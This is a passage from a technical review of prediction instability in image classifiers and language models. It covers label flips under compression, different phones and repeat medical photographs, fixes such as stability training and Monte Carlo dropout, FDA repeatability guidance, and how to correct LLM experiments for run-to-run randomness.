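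The average score was 66% for the originals and 70% for the WhatsApp copies. It is worrying that models for a lung disease so often rely on areas outside the lungs, though the 40% cut-off may exaggerate the problem. If the lungs take up a third of the picture, a heatmap spread evenly over the picture would count as out-of-lung.

COVIDMT lowered the score for ResNeXt-50 from 67.11% to 31.67% on the originals and from 68% to 32% on the copies. The study reports this as a 35% improvement, measured in percentage points, but the relative reduction is 53%. The 40% reduction in flips is relative and equals a drop of only about 2.8 percentage points.

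Antony and colleagues attribute both flips and out-of-lung heatmaps to the network having learned accidental features of the images. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Compression raised the out-of-lung score by only four points, so most of the out-of-lung focus was present before WhatsApp compressed the files. A model that relies on a corner label, as in the earlier example, can also be stable. The COVID-Net models had out-of-lung scores as high as 70%, yet three of the four had the lowest PI Scores in the study. COVIDMT improved both measures, but it changed both the tasks and the training data, so the two improvements could have separate causes.

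WaCXR could provide a much better test of whether reliance on areas outside the lungs causes flips. If it does, the same model's predictions should flip more often on X-rays whose heatmaps highlight those areas than on other X-rays. The study doesn't report this comparison.

### One picture, five phones

Cidon and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when the photograph is taken. They placed five phones on a mount in front of a computer screen, in a room with light-blocking curtains. The phones were a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and cheaper models from LG, HTC and Motorola. The screen showed pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app on each phone photographed each one. They repeated this from five angles and ran the same MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, on all the photographs. They then checked by hand whether each label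 was correct.

The network was right on 59% to 64% of the photographs, depending on the phone. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, it was right with at least one phone and wrong with another.

This is an any-flip rate, so it is not directly comparable with a PI Score, but we can use it to work out a range for how often two of the five phones disagree. When the phones disagree about a picture, either one differs from the other four, in which case 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, or they split two against three, in which case 6 of the 10 do. Two phones chosen at random therefore disagree about whether the label is correct on between 5.6% and 10.2% of the pictures. That is similar to the range of PI Scores for WhatsApp, although the tasks and networks are different.

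The measure leaves out pictures that the network got wrong with every phone, even if it called the same purse a "pillow" with one phone and something else with another. Average accuracy was about 61% and 15% of pictures were unstable, so the network must have mislabeled between 27% and 36% of the pictures with all five phones. Nobody can tell from the published figures how often the wrong label changed from phone to phone. Users would notice such changes, for instance in an app that sorts their photographs by subject.

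A model's predictions can change even between photographs taken with the same phone. Two photographs of a water bottle, taken about a second apart by the same untouched Galaxy S10, got the labels "bubble" and "water bottle". Light sensors always add some random noise, so no two photographs are identical. Repeat photographs with one phone produced much less instability than photographs with different phones.

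Most of the unstable pictures were probably near ties between labels, since the network's confidence in them was typically low and about the same whether the label was right or wrong. For a smaller group, the network was very confident with one phone and unsure with another. A rule that sends low-confidence photographs to a human would flag those pictures when they were taken with one phone but not the other.

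### Which part of the phone causes the flips

To find the causes, Cidon and colleagues changed one step at a time. For the first three tests in the table, they used the iPhone's and the Samsung's raw photographs, which hold the sensor's data before the usual processing. For the fourth, they sent identical image files to five other phones and ran the network on each phone.

The tests compare different numbers of versions, so the published percentages are hard to rank. The last column converts them into the share of pictures on which an average pair of versions disagrees, using the same counting argument as for the five phones.

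| What differed | Versions | Accuracy | Unstable pictures | Average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 3 | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 4 | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% | 4.8–6.4% |
| Software that converts the raw data | 2 | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.11% | 14.1% |
| Processor and operating system | 5 | not given | 0.64% | 0.4% |

Converting the raw data had by far the largest effect. In a phone, the image signal processor does this conversion, which includes correcting colours and removing noise. Phones don't give researchers full access to it, so the experiment used two desktop programs instead, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop. Here the direction of the changes follows from the published accuracies. The network was right on 9.5% of the pictures only when ImageMagick converted them, and on 4.7% only when Photoshop did.

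The processor had no measurable effect. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones gave the same results as each other but different results from the other three. Their software decoded JPEG files into slightly different pixel values, which changed the model's predictions. With PNG files, all five phones gave identical results.

One experiment by Cidon and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that differences in image processing and compression explain most of the instability between phones. They had the iPhone and the Samsung save raw photographs as well as JPEGs, and converted all the raw files with the same program. This should have removed most differences in processing and compression, but instability fell by only 11.5% on average. They suggest that the phones had already partly processed the "raw" files, which may be true. It may also be that the phones' lenses and sensors matter more than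 they concluded, or that Photoshop and ImageMagick differ from each other more than two phones do. The percentages from the separate tests can't settle this, and they can't be added to give a total, because the same near ties can flip in several tests.

*Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), a study of using phones to measure how cloudy water is, lists sensor response, lenses, exposure, white balance, sharpening and software updates among the possible sources of difference. It notes that a closed box with fixed lighting does not remove the phone's own processing, and recommends photographing the same samples with each phone. Updates keep changing that processing, and the phones and network in the 2020 experiment are now so old that its percentages are mainly of historical interest.

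### Stability training

Cidon and colleagues also tried to reduce the flips, using a method that Zheng and colleagues had published in 2016. Ordinary training rewards a network only for correct labels. Stability training adds a penalty for treating an image x and an altered copy x′ differently:

L(x, x′) = L₀(x) + α Lₛ(x, x′)

L₀ is the usual classification error on the original image. Lₛ measures the difference between the network's responses to the two images, and α sets how much this difference counts. They tried two versions of Lₛ. One uses relative entropy to compare the probabilities that the network gives to each class. The other measures the distance between the lists of features that the network computes just before its final layer.

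They fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on the Samsung photographs and tried four sources for the altered copy:

- the iPhone's photograph of the same picture
- a photograph from a small set of ten iPhone photographs per class
- the Samsung photograph with random changes in hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality
- the Samsung photograph with Gaussian noise

The table gives the instability between the two phones afterwards.

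| Altered copy | Comparing features | Comparing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Matching iPhone photograph | 3.91% | 6.32% |
| Ten iPhone photographs per class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| Random changes in colour and compression | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |

All eight versions of stability training did better than ordinary fine-tuning, and according to the paper they also raised accuracy slightly. The most practical result is probably the 4.52% for random changes in colour and compression, since a developer can make those changes without buying each new phone.

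The table doesn't support the 75% reduction claimed in the paper's abstract. The largest drop, from 7.22% to 3.91%, is 46%. A 75% reduction to 3.91% would have to start from about 15.6%, which is close to the original network's instability across five phones. If that was the comparison, much of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning on photographs of the five kinds of object and from testing two phones instead of five.

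The test set also seems to have been small. All ten percentages are close to multiples of 0.301%, which suggests about 332 pairs. The best-scoring version would then have had 13 unstable pairs, compared with 24 for ordinary fine-tuning. McNemar's test would give a p-value between 0.001 and 0.10, depending on how many pairs were unstable under both. The versions at 3.91%, 4.22% and 4.52% differ by one or two pairs, which is too few to tell which is best.

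For tasks where a user can choose from a short list, an easier option is to show the network's top three labels. Counting the network as right if the correct label is among them reduced instability by about 30%. This doesn't help a doctor decide whether a patient is infected, because a list of both answers always includes the right one.

### Later tests with compressed medical images

Several newer studies test medical models on compressed images, but most report accuracy or detection rates, not the number of flips. In *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate*, Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) ran commercial software on chest X-rays of 335 patients who had surgery for lung nodules. The software found the nodule in 188 patients without compression, in 184 when the files were a tenth of their original size, and in 175 when they were a fiftieth. The researchers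 write that they know of no earlier report on AI software and compressed images, although the WhatsApp study had appeared more than two years before.

Their significance tests make it possible to narrow down the number of flips. With two outcomes, the test they used is the same as McNemar's. In its standard form, it gives a significant result at the 5% level if

(a − b)²/(a + b) > 3.84

where a is the number of nodules that the software lost after compression and b is the number it gained. Between the uncompressed files and the smallest ones, a − b is 13 and the result was significant. The total a + b must then lie between 13 and 43, so the software changed its answer for 3.9% to 12.8% of patients. Between the uncompressed files and the tenfold compression, a − b is 4 and the result was not significant, which means that at least 6 patients had a different result. A reader who saw only the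 totals might think that tenfold compression affected 4.

Some of these flips may not be due to flaws in the software, since heavy compression can also affect human readers. Kohzai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human readers did about as well with tenfold compression as without it, but were less accurate at fiftyfold. The average WaCXR file fell between these levels, shrinking about nineteenfold, but WhatsApp uses a different compression method and the files were already JPEGs before they were sent.

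In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, a network that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, was still 90% accurate when JPEG compression made the files 70% smaller, and just over 81% accurate when it made them 90% smaller. Given these error rates, the predictions at the two levels could differ for about 9% to 29% of the images, although the study describes the network as surprisingly resilient to compression. Blur did more harm than other changes that reduced image quality by a similar amount.

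Models that outline organs or tumours seem to tolerate compression better. *The Effect of Lossy Compression on 3D Medical Images Segmentation* (2024) found that twentyfold compression caused no loss of quality on four datasets, and that networks trained only on uncompressed scans did equally well on compressed ones. *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency* found differences of less than 2% in lung cancer tissue at compression rates of up to 10. These results are compatible with the WhatsApp study because both segmentation papers score how well a predicted outline overlaps the correct one, and a few misplaced pixels along the edge hardly change that score. A classifier gives the whole image one label, so a small change in its score can reverse the answer.

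### Photographs of X-rays

A group of studies from 2020 tested how well models perform on X-rays that a doctor has photographed with a phone. *CheXpedition* (2020) measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. The models' average AUC was 0.924 on the original X-rays and 0.916 on phone photographs. *CheXphotogenic* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) tested eight models by different developers without adjusting them. Several did worse on photographs, though some still performed about as well as radiologists.

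A model's AUC can stay nearly constant while many of its predictions flip, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. Suppose photographing X-rays lowers every patient's score by 0.1. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but with a fixed threshold of 0.5, every patient whose original score was between 0.5 and 0.6 changes from "positive" to "negative". A developer could correct this particular fault by lowering the threshold for photographs, if the software can identify them.

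*CheXphoto* (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020) provides more than 10,000 phone photographs and simulated photographs of X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. The digital originals are also available, so anyone can run a current model on both versions and count how often the label changes.

*Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method* tested a chest X-ray model on ten photographs of each of 202 X-rays. One doctor took nine of the ten under the same lighting, using three phones and three computer monitors, and the tenth in a brighter room. Researchers can use these photographs to calculate a flip rate for each X-ray and check whether the flips depend on the phone, the monitor or the lighting.

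## Repeat images of the same patient

If a nurse photographs the same cervix twice within a few minutes, the two pictures will differ in camera position, lighting and focus, but the woman's diagnosis is the same. If a model labels one picture "normal" and the other "precancer", at least one label is wrong. Test-retest repeatability is the agreement between a model's outputs on pairs like this. The share of patients whose two labels differ is an estimate of prediction instability.

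The design suits medicine because the perturbations arise in ordinary clinical work. A repeat photograph includes effects that the WhatsApp test left out, such as how steadily the nurse holds the camera or whether the patient moves, and these effects are about as large as they are in practice.

Neither picture is the original, which changes the arithmetic a little. Suppose a model would label a share q of all possible photographs of one patient "positive". Two random photographs get different labels with probability

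2q(1 − q)

because the first can be positive and the second negative, or the other way round. With q = 0.1, a single photograph gets the patient's less common label 10% of the time, but two photographs disagree 18% of the time.

### Disagreement in four medical tasks

Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, measured disagreement on four tasks: grading osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, detecting precancer in photographs of the cervix, estimating breast density in mammograms, and grading retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. For each task they trained four kinds of model: a classifier with two classes, a classifier with three to five classes, an ordinal model that also used the order of the grades, and a regression model whose severity score they cut into grades at equal intervals.

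The table gives the percentage of patients whose images did not all get the same label. The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary model, and the second is for a version with Monte Carlo dropout, explained below.

| Task | Two classes | Several classes | Ordinal | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee osteoarthritis | 5% → 2% | 25% → 10% | 15% → 8% | 19% → 14% |
| Cervical precancer | 23% → 13% | 38% → 24% | 37% → 28% | 31% → 19% |
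| Breast density | 22% → 19% | 54% → 45% | 52% → 44% | 39% → 40% |
| Retinopathy | 31% → 25% | 23% → 23% | 31% → 29% | 16% → 47% |

Only the cervical row comes from true retests, with two photographs from the same session. The other rows need more care:

- **Knee:** the dataset had one X-ray per knee and visit, so Lemay and colleagues mirrored it to make the second. This is a computer-generated change, like those in the shift experiments.
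- **Breast:** the images are different standard views, about five per patient, so the figures are any-flip rates. With exactly five images, the counting argument used for the five phones turns the two-class model's 22% into about 9% to 13% for an average pair.
- **Retinopathy:** the models learned only from photographs of the back of the eye, but the test added two side views. Doctors define the disease mainly by blood vessels at the back, so a side view may show less of the evidence.

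The knee results are still informative because a quarter of the five-grade labels changed even though training had included mirrored X-rays. The team's blog post, also titled *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, shows an X-ray that the network graded 2 (mild) but graded 0 (normal) when mirrored. An expert had graded the knee 1 (doubtful).

The two-class cervical model is the best test among the four tasks, and its instability is high, at 23% (95% interval about 18% to 28%). Borderline patients can't explain this figure, because Lemay and colleagues excluded the third of photographs with an equivocal diagnosis from this model's data. In the most extreme published example, two photographs of the same precancerous cervix from the same visit scored 0.01 and 0.98, where 1 means precancer.

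### Limits of agreement

The percentage of changed labels does not show how far the scores moved. Medical researchers often report this separately with a Bland–Altman plot. For each patient, they subtract one score from the other and plot the difference against the mean of the two scores. The 95% limits of agreement are the values between which 95% of the differences fall. If the differences follow a normal curve, the limits are

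mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

The differences in the four tasks were not normally distributed, so Lemay and colleagues ranked them and took the limits directly from the ranking. They express the result as a fraction of the score's possible range, and for the two-class cervical model it was 0.68. If 0.68 is the full width of the interval, which is the milder reading, the limits are about ±0.34, and a change in score from 0.35 to 0.65 on a second photograph would not be unusual.

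Limits of agreement of ±30% also appear in an earlier study of chest X-rays by Kim and colleagues (2020), which Lemay and colleagues cite.

### Why flips gather at class boundaries

The flip-rate formula for a linear classifier also applies to repeat photographs if one patient's scores follow a normal curve. Each photograph's score then falls on the opposite side of the threshold from the patient's average score with probability q = Φ(−m/σ), where m is the distance from the average to the threshold and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Two photographs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when the average is at the threshold, 27% when it is 1σ away and 4% when it is 2σ away.

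In the plots by Lemay and colleagues, the differences between scores were also larger near the class boundaries. This is partly because scores must lie between 0 and 1. Two scores with a mean of 0.1 can differ by at most 0.2, while two with a mean of 0.5 can differ by as much as 1. The cervix that scored 0.01 and 0.98 has a mean of 0.495, so it appears in the middle of the plot although neither score was near 0.5.

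Few of the pairs in the middle had a difference close to zero, and geometry doesn't explain why. The models tended to give a confident answer for each photograph of a borderline patient, and not always the same answer for both. If the scores reflected doubt, both photographs would score about 0.5. Lemay and colleagues attribute the confident answers to training, which favors them over scores in between. A doctor who sees a score of 0.98 therefore can't be sure that a second photograph would get the same label.

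### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on:

1. Run the same image through the network many times, with different parts switched off each time.
2. Average the scores.
3. Turn the average into a label in the usual way.

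Lemay and colleagues ran each image through the network 50 times, with a dropout rate of 10% or 20% depending on the task. Averaging the predictions probably helps because the thinned networks disagree on a borderline image. Their average then lies between the extremes, and a slightly different photograph changes only some of the predictions. Randomized smoothing averages in a similar way, but it adds the randomness to the image instead of the network and provides a guarantee that Monte Carlo dropout does not.

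Across the twelve non-regression models, disagreement fell by 7 percentage points on average, from about 30% to 22.5%, and the limits of agreement narrowed by 16 points. Averaging more than about 20 runs brought no further gain. We'd expect this, because the random error in an average of 20 runs is already only 22% of the error in a single run, and more runs cannot remove the difference between two photographs. Networks trained with dropout were also more repeatable even with a single run instead of 50, so a clinic with slow computers could get part of the benefit without the extra runs.

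More agreement can also mean more repeated mistakes. Accuracy and disagreement together show how far this happened for the two-class cervical model, if we assume that both figures describe the same patients. Accuracy was 73% without Monte Carlo dropout and 75% with it. Patients with one correct and one wrong label contribute half their share to accuracy, so the rest follows by subtraction:

| Labels on the two photographs | Ordinary model | Monte Carlo dropout |
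|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| One correct, one wrong | 23% | 13% |
| Both wrong | 15.5% | 18.5% |

Disagreement fell by 10 points, of which about 7 moved to consistently correct and 3 to consistently wrong. This split is rough because both accuracies have an uncertainty of about 3 points. On these figures the method is still an improvement, but a smaller one than the drop in disagreement suggests. The women in the bottom row are also harder to find, because the model's outputs for their two photographs no longer differ.

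Regression models improved less consistently. For retinopathy, Monte Carlo dropout raised disagreement from 16% to 47% and lowered accuracy from 86% to 79%, yet the limits of agreement stayed at 0.33. The scores of a typical pair were therefore about as far apart as before, but far more pairs lay on opposite sides of a cut-off between grades. Averaging likely moved many scores closer to one of these fixed cut-offs. If so, choosing new cut-offs for the averaged scores might have reversed much of the rise in disagreement and the drop in accuracy.

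Lemay and colleagues say in their discussion that the method failed to make regression more repeatable on two tasks, cervical precancer and retinopathy. But their results show a fall from 31% to 19% for cervical precancer, and no improvement for breast density. They also trained each model only once, so chance variation in training may account for some of the smaller differences.

### Repeat photographs in Zambia

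A cervical screening study in Lusaka gives more detail, because it includes every combination of labels. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* (Parham, Egemen and colleagues, 2023) tested a network that labels a photograph "normal", "indeterminate" or "precancer" (which includes cancer). Nurses took about three photographs of each woman with the same model of phone, a Samsung Galaxy J8. The table compares the network's labels on the first two photographs of 920 women.

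| | Other photograph: normal | Other photograph: indeterminate | Other photograph: precancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph: normal | 377 | 67 | 15 | 459 |
| One photograph: indeterminate | 56 | 175 | 33 | 264 |
| One photograph: precancer | 8 | 19 | 170 | 197 |
| Total | 441 | 261 | 218 | 920 |

The labels agree for 722 women (377 + 175 + 170) and differ for 198, so the flip rate is 21.5%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 24%. Parham and colleagues found similar results when they compared each of these two photographs with the third.

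"Indeterminate" was the least stable label, probably because it borders both of the others. When one photograph was labeled "indeterminate", the other was too in only 67% of cases, compared with 84% for "normal" and 82% for "precancer". If a woman's first photograph is labeled "precancer", there is a 5.5% chance that a second would be labeled "normal".

### Weighting flips by their consequences

The 198 flips vary in seriousness. In 123 pairs the labels were "normal" and "indeterminate", and in 52 they were "indeterminate" and "precancer". The other 23 pairs, from 2.5% of all women, switched between "normal" and "precancer", a change of special interest to Parham and colleagues. With so few cases, the 95% interval for this rate is wide, from about 1.6% to 3.7%.

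How much a flip matters depends on what the clinic does with each label. If it follows up every woman whose label is not "normal", a change from "indeterminate" to "precancer" may make little difference. If it treats only "precancer", a change from "normal" to "indeterminate" makes none. The same table then gives different rates:

| What the clinic does | Pairs with different outcomes | Share of women |
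|---|---|---|
| Handles each of the three labels differently | 198 | 21.5% |
| Follows up "indeterminate" and "precancer" alike | 146 | 15.9% |
| Treats only "precancer" | 75 | 8.2% |

A more general version gives each kind of disagreement a cost:

weighted instability = Σ c(i, j) × P(i, j)

Here P(i, j) is the share of pairs with labels i and j, and c(i, j) is the harm expected from that disagreement. Setting c(i, j) to 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match gives the ordinary flip rate. Parham and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.72, which weights disagreements by the distance between the labels, not by estimated harm.

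The effect of a flip also depends on the results of other tests. In the proposed programme, women would first take a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of most cervical cancer, and only those with a high-risk type would have a photograph taken. Among women with HIV who carried HPV 16, the most dangerous type, the risk of precancer or cancer was 72% after the label "precancer", 27% after "indeterminate" and 21% after "normal". Parham and colleagues give an example of a rule that would refer everyone with a risk of at least 21%. Under that rule, all of these women would be referred whatever the label, so a flip would not affect their referral.

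The flip rate in the programme could also differ from 21.5%, because 64% of the women in the test set did not have high-risk HPV and would not be photographed in the programme. A separate table for each HPV group would show whether it does.

The harm from even the 23 large jumps is hard to judge without the women's biopsy results. Calling a precancer "normal" is usually worse than sending a healthy woman for an unnecessary examination, but the table doesn't show which of these errors occurred. Fewer than 90 women in the test set had precancer or cancer, and the jumps could include anywhere from none to about a quarter of them.

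### Photograph, patient or model

A flip on a repeat photograph could have several causes. The second photograph may be too blurred for anyone to read, or the patient may have moved so that part of the cervix is out of view. The network may also be oversensitive to a harmless change. The test-retest design counts all of these flips together, although a clinic would deal with the first two causes by training its nurses or retaking the picture, and the developer would have to fix the third.

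Experimenters can separate some of the causes by altering one image at a time. Lemay and colleagues report that in the chest X-ray study by Kim and colleagues, blurring or sharpening the images led to more variability than changes in position did. Running the same file twice does not help, since a fixed network normally returns the same output. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026), a systematic review of dental X-ray models, calls this "deterministic repeatability" and warns against mistaking it for stability across new images. None of the studies it covers took a second X-ray.

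Results from repeat pictures taken with one camera are also a poor guide to results with another. The Zambian network was trained on more than 150,000 images, but none came from the Galaxy J8, and at first it could hardly tell healthy from diseased on the phone's photographs. Parham and colleagues got reasonable results only after adding images from 40 women in each class to the training and validation data. The 21.5% figure comes from this retrained network.

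Neither Lemay and colleagues nor Parham and colleagues report how often human experts change their own diagnosis between paired photographs, so it's hard to judge whether 21.5% is worse than what a patient can expect from a doctor. A future study could mix both photographs of each woman and some exact duplicates into a large set, then ask experts to label every picture without knowing which ones belong together. Disagreement on the duplicates would measure the experts' own inconsistency, and any additional disagreement on the repeat photographs would measure the effect of the changed picture.

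The experts' labels would also help explain individual flips. If the network's label changes but the experts label both photographs correctly, the network is probably at fault. If the experts' labels change too, the photographs probably differ in what they show. Lemay and colleagues expect the network and the experts to be inconsistent on some of the same images, because a network that learns from experts' labels is likely to be unstable on images that experts disagree about.

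### Repeat scans in 2025 and 2026

Most recent test-retest studies examine models that measure a quantity rather than choose a label. *Deep learning models for deriving optimised measures of fat and muscle mass* (2025) compares 19 networks on repeated MRI scans, and notes that test-retest precision "has seldom been assessed" because it requires two scans before any treatment. The typical variation between a person's two scans ranged from about 2% of the measurement for the main class of muscle to more than 20% for a much smaller class.

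For the least repeatable tissue, the variation was between 22% and 25% for all 19 networks, although their architectures differed. The cause is therefore more likely to be the scans, the small size of the tissue, or something the networks share, such as their training data. Architecture mattered more for one of the two classes of fat, where the variation was about 10% for convolutional networks and 14% for transformers.

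Studies of brain age, in which a network estimates a person's age from a brain scan, often report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. *From Infancy to Aging* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.994 for its best model and a standard deviation of 1.71 years for the differences between repeat scans. The ICC is so high partly because the people tested must have differed widely in age. If their true scores had a standard deviation of only 3 years, the same differences between scans would give an ICC of about 0.86.

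An ICC also doesn't directly measure how often decisions flip, but the standard deviation of the differences can be used to estimate this. Dividing 1.71 by √2 gives a standard deviation of 1.2 years for a single scan. Suppose a clinic investigated everyone whose estimated age was at least 5 years above their real age. If the errors follow a normal curve, a person whose average excess is 6.2 years would get different decisions from two scans about 27% of the time.

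The time between images matters too. *Repeatability of Semi-Quantitative and Volumetric Features from Artificial-Intelligence-Guided Lesion Segmentation* (2026) used scans of prostate cancer patients taken up to seven days apart. A tumour probably changes little in a week, but it is safer to assume that nothing has changed between photographs taken minutes apart.

### What the US regulator asks for

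The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses repeat testing in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft guidance for developers. Taylor reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, so it was still a draft in early October 2026.

The FDA defines repeatability as the "closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions". Reproducibility is the same agreement under "different, pre-specified conditions", such as another operator or device. The Zambian pairs test repeatability, while Cidon and colleagues' five-phone experiment tests reproducibility.

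The draft asks developers to evaluate both "when feasible, and appropriate", and allows them to use simulated data and test objects as well as patients. A device that estimates something doctors already measure by an accepted method may need a dedicated study, but FDA does not expect one for every diagnostic device. For example, repeated X-rays would expose patients to extra radiation, and a monitor that tracks a constantly changing quantity never measures the same state twice.

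The FDA also warns that image classifiers may be sensitive to shifts, rotation, lighting and random noise, and that this sensitivity could be common in software that uses an ordinary smartphone camera, such as apps that analyse skin lesions. It adds that repeat tests, which can be run without knowing the correct diagnoses, may give a company a cheap way to improve its model before a large clinical trial.

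The recommended statistics are the standard deviation of a continuous output, such as a probability score, for the same patient, and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Both are less suitable for classifiers. The coefficient works well for a quantity like muscle volume but can mislead for a probability. Scores of 0.01 and 0.03 have a coefficient of 71%, and scores of 0.45 and 0.55 have a coefficient of 14%, yet only the second pair crosses a threshold of 0.5. Limits of agreement can also mislead. For the retinopathy regression model, they stayed the same while disagreement tripled. Developers of classifiers should also report the flip rate, preferably with the full table of label pairs.

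Software that rejects poor images before they reach the model can make these figures look better than they are. The FDA describes two skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model. The app that rejects more photographs will probably appear more accurate, because some of the rejected images are good photographs of difficult cases. The same would apply to repeatability, because difficult cases are often near a class boundary. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected images and repeating the analysis assuming the model would have got them all wrong. The equivalent for a repeat test would be to count every pair with a rejected image as a flip.

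Generative models complicate repeat testing further. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, not guidance, on medical devices that use them (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, according to the paper, such devices can produce variable outputs for similar inputs. If a device's answer can change even when the file doesn't, a developer would have to run each photograph several times to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the second photograph.

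## Experiments on language models and vision-language models

Two outputs of a language model can differ in wording and still give the same answer, so an experimenter needs a rule for when two texts count as the same answer. Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the answer can change even when the input does not. The experimenter needs to know how often this happens before attributing a change in the answer to a perturbation.

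### Reducing text to an answer

Prediction instability is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions. *Same Answer, Different Representations* computes the probability that a vision-language model assigns to each option and takes the most probable option as the prediction. This removes the randomness of sampling, but the result can differ from what the model would have written. Under this scoring, Qwen3-VL-32B was right on only 44.1% of questions and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B on 65.7%, so the method probably misrepresents the larger model.

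Another way to measure instability is to ask for a "yes" or "no". Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this with medical advice in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, using a small language model to extract the answer from each response. If two responses give the same advice but the extraction is wrong for one of them, the pair counts as a flip.

To measure flips in free-text outputs, researchers need to sort the outputs into categories, so that a change of wording alone doesn't count as a flip. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Gates for Multimodal Large Language Models in Dental Image Interpretation*, De Menezes, Malaspina and colleagues (2026) wrote a coding dictionary before comparing reports on dental X-rays. It puts "mesially inclined" and "mesioangulated" in one category, because both mean that the tooth tilts forward. The flip rate depends on how fine the categories are, since splitting a category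 can add flips but cannot remove any.

### The rerun baseline

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and, in normal use, draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. A study that runs each version of an input only once will count output changes caused by these random draws as instability under the perturbation.

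Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability q on the original input and q′ on the altered one. One run on each gives different answers with probability

q(1 − q′) + q′(1 − q)

Two runs on the original differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and two runs on the altered input with probability 2q′(1 − q′). Subtracting the average of these two rerun rates from the rate above leaves exactly

(q − q′)²

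With q = 0.9 and q′ = 0.7, the original and altered inputs get different answers 34% of the time. Two runs on the same input differ 18% of the time for the original and 42% for the altered input, an average of 30%, so the shift from 0.9 to 0.7 accounts for only 4 points. An experimenter who reran only the original would subtract 18% from 34% and get 16 points. The other 12 points arise because the answers are more random on the altered input. This is also an effect of the perturbation, but it calls for a different remedy, such as taking the majority answer of several runs.

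Experimenters should run the original and perturbed inputs at least twice each. They should report how often the answer changes between identical runs of each input (the rerun rate) beside how often it changes after the perturbation. If they can use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, the rerun rate should be close to zero. But users who receive sampled answers will still see answers change between identical runs.

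The dental study shows how large this baseline can be. De Menezes and colleagues gave 40 X-rays of impacted lower molars to the GPT-5.6 High option in ChatGPT, whose web page has no temperature setting. They used three prompts: a short one, one with five steps and a final check, and a long one with 10 stages and 35 control blocks, which tell the model to verify each stage before going on. They then repeated the whole test in new chats. The table gives the percentage of X-rays that got the same answer in both runs.

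| Question | Short prompt | Five steps | Ten stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the jaw | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tooth number | 90.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Eruption status | 92.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Angle of the tooth | 87.5% | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Relation to the nerve canal | 92.5% | 85.0% | 52.5% |

With the ten-stage prompt, the answer about the nerve canal changed for 19 of 40 X-rays even though the input was identical (the 95% interval for agreement is 37.5% to 67.1%). If 48% of the answers to this question changed after the images were slightly blurred, the blur might have had no effect. For the question about the side of the jaw, the same 48% would be almost entirely due to the blur. One baseline for the whole model is not enough, because the rate of change on identical inputs depends on both the question and the prompt.

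The least repeatable prompt was also the most accurate on the nerve canal, with 31 correct answers in the first run, compared with 7 for the short prompt. The short prompt produced 33 wrong answers in that run, and only 3 of its 40 answers changed in the second, so at least 30 X-rays got the same wrong answer twice.

For the ten-stage prompt, the first run had only 9 errors. If each X-ray has one correct category, each of the 19 answers that changed was wrong in at least one run, so the second run must have had at least 10 errors. Some of the changes may instead come from how the reports were coded. De Menezes and colleagues note that their dictionary could code a report as "not evaluable" if it described the tooth as close to the canal but added that a flat image cannot settle the matter, so two reports with nearly the same content could be put in different categories. The accuracy figures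 are also open to doubt because they rest on one radiologist's scoring. Two dentists who judged the same reports agreed with each other 85% of the time on this question, but each agreed with the radiologist only 37.5% of the time.

### Rewording patient messages

Gourabathina and colleagues made 600 altered versions of 200 medical cases. Half of the cases came from patient questions. For these, a language model swapped the patient's gender, removed mentions of it, added uncertain phrases, or added colourful phrases. The other half came mostly from exam questions and skin-disease cases. GPT-4 turned each of these into a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and then into a summary of the patient's replies.

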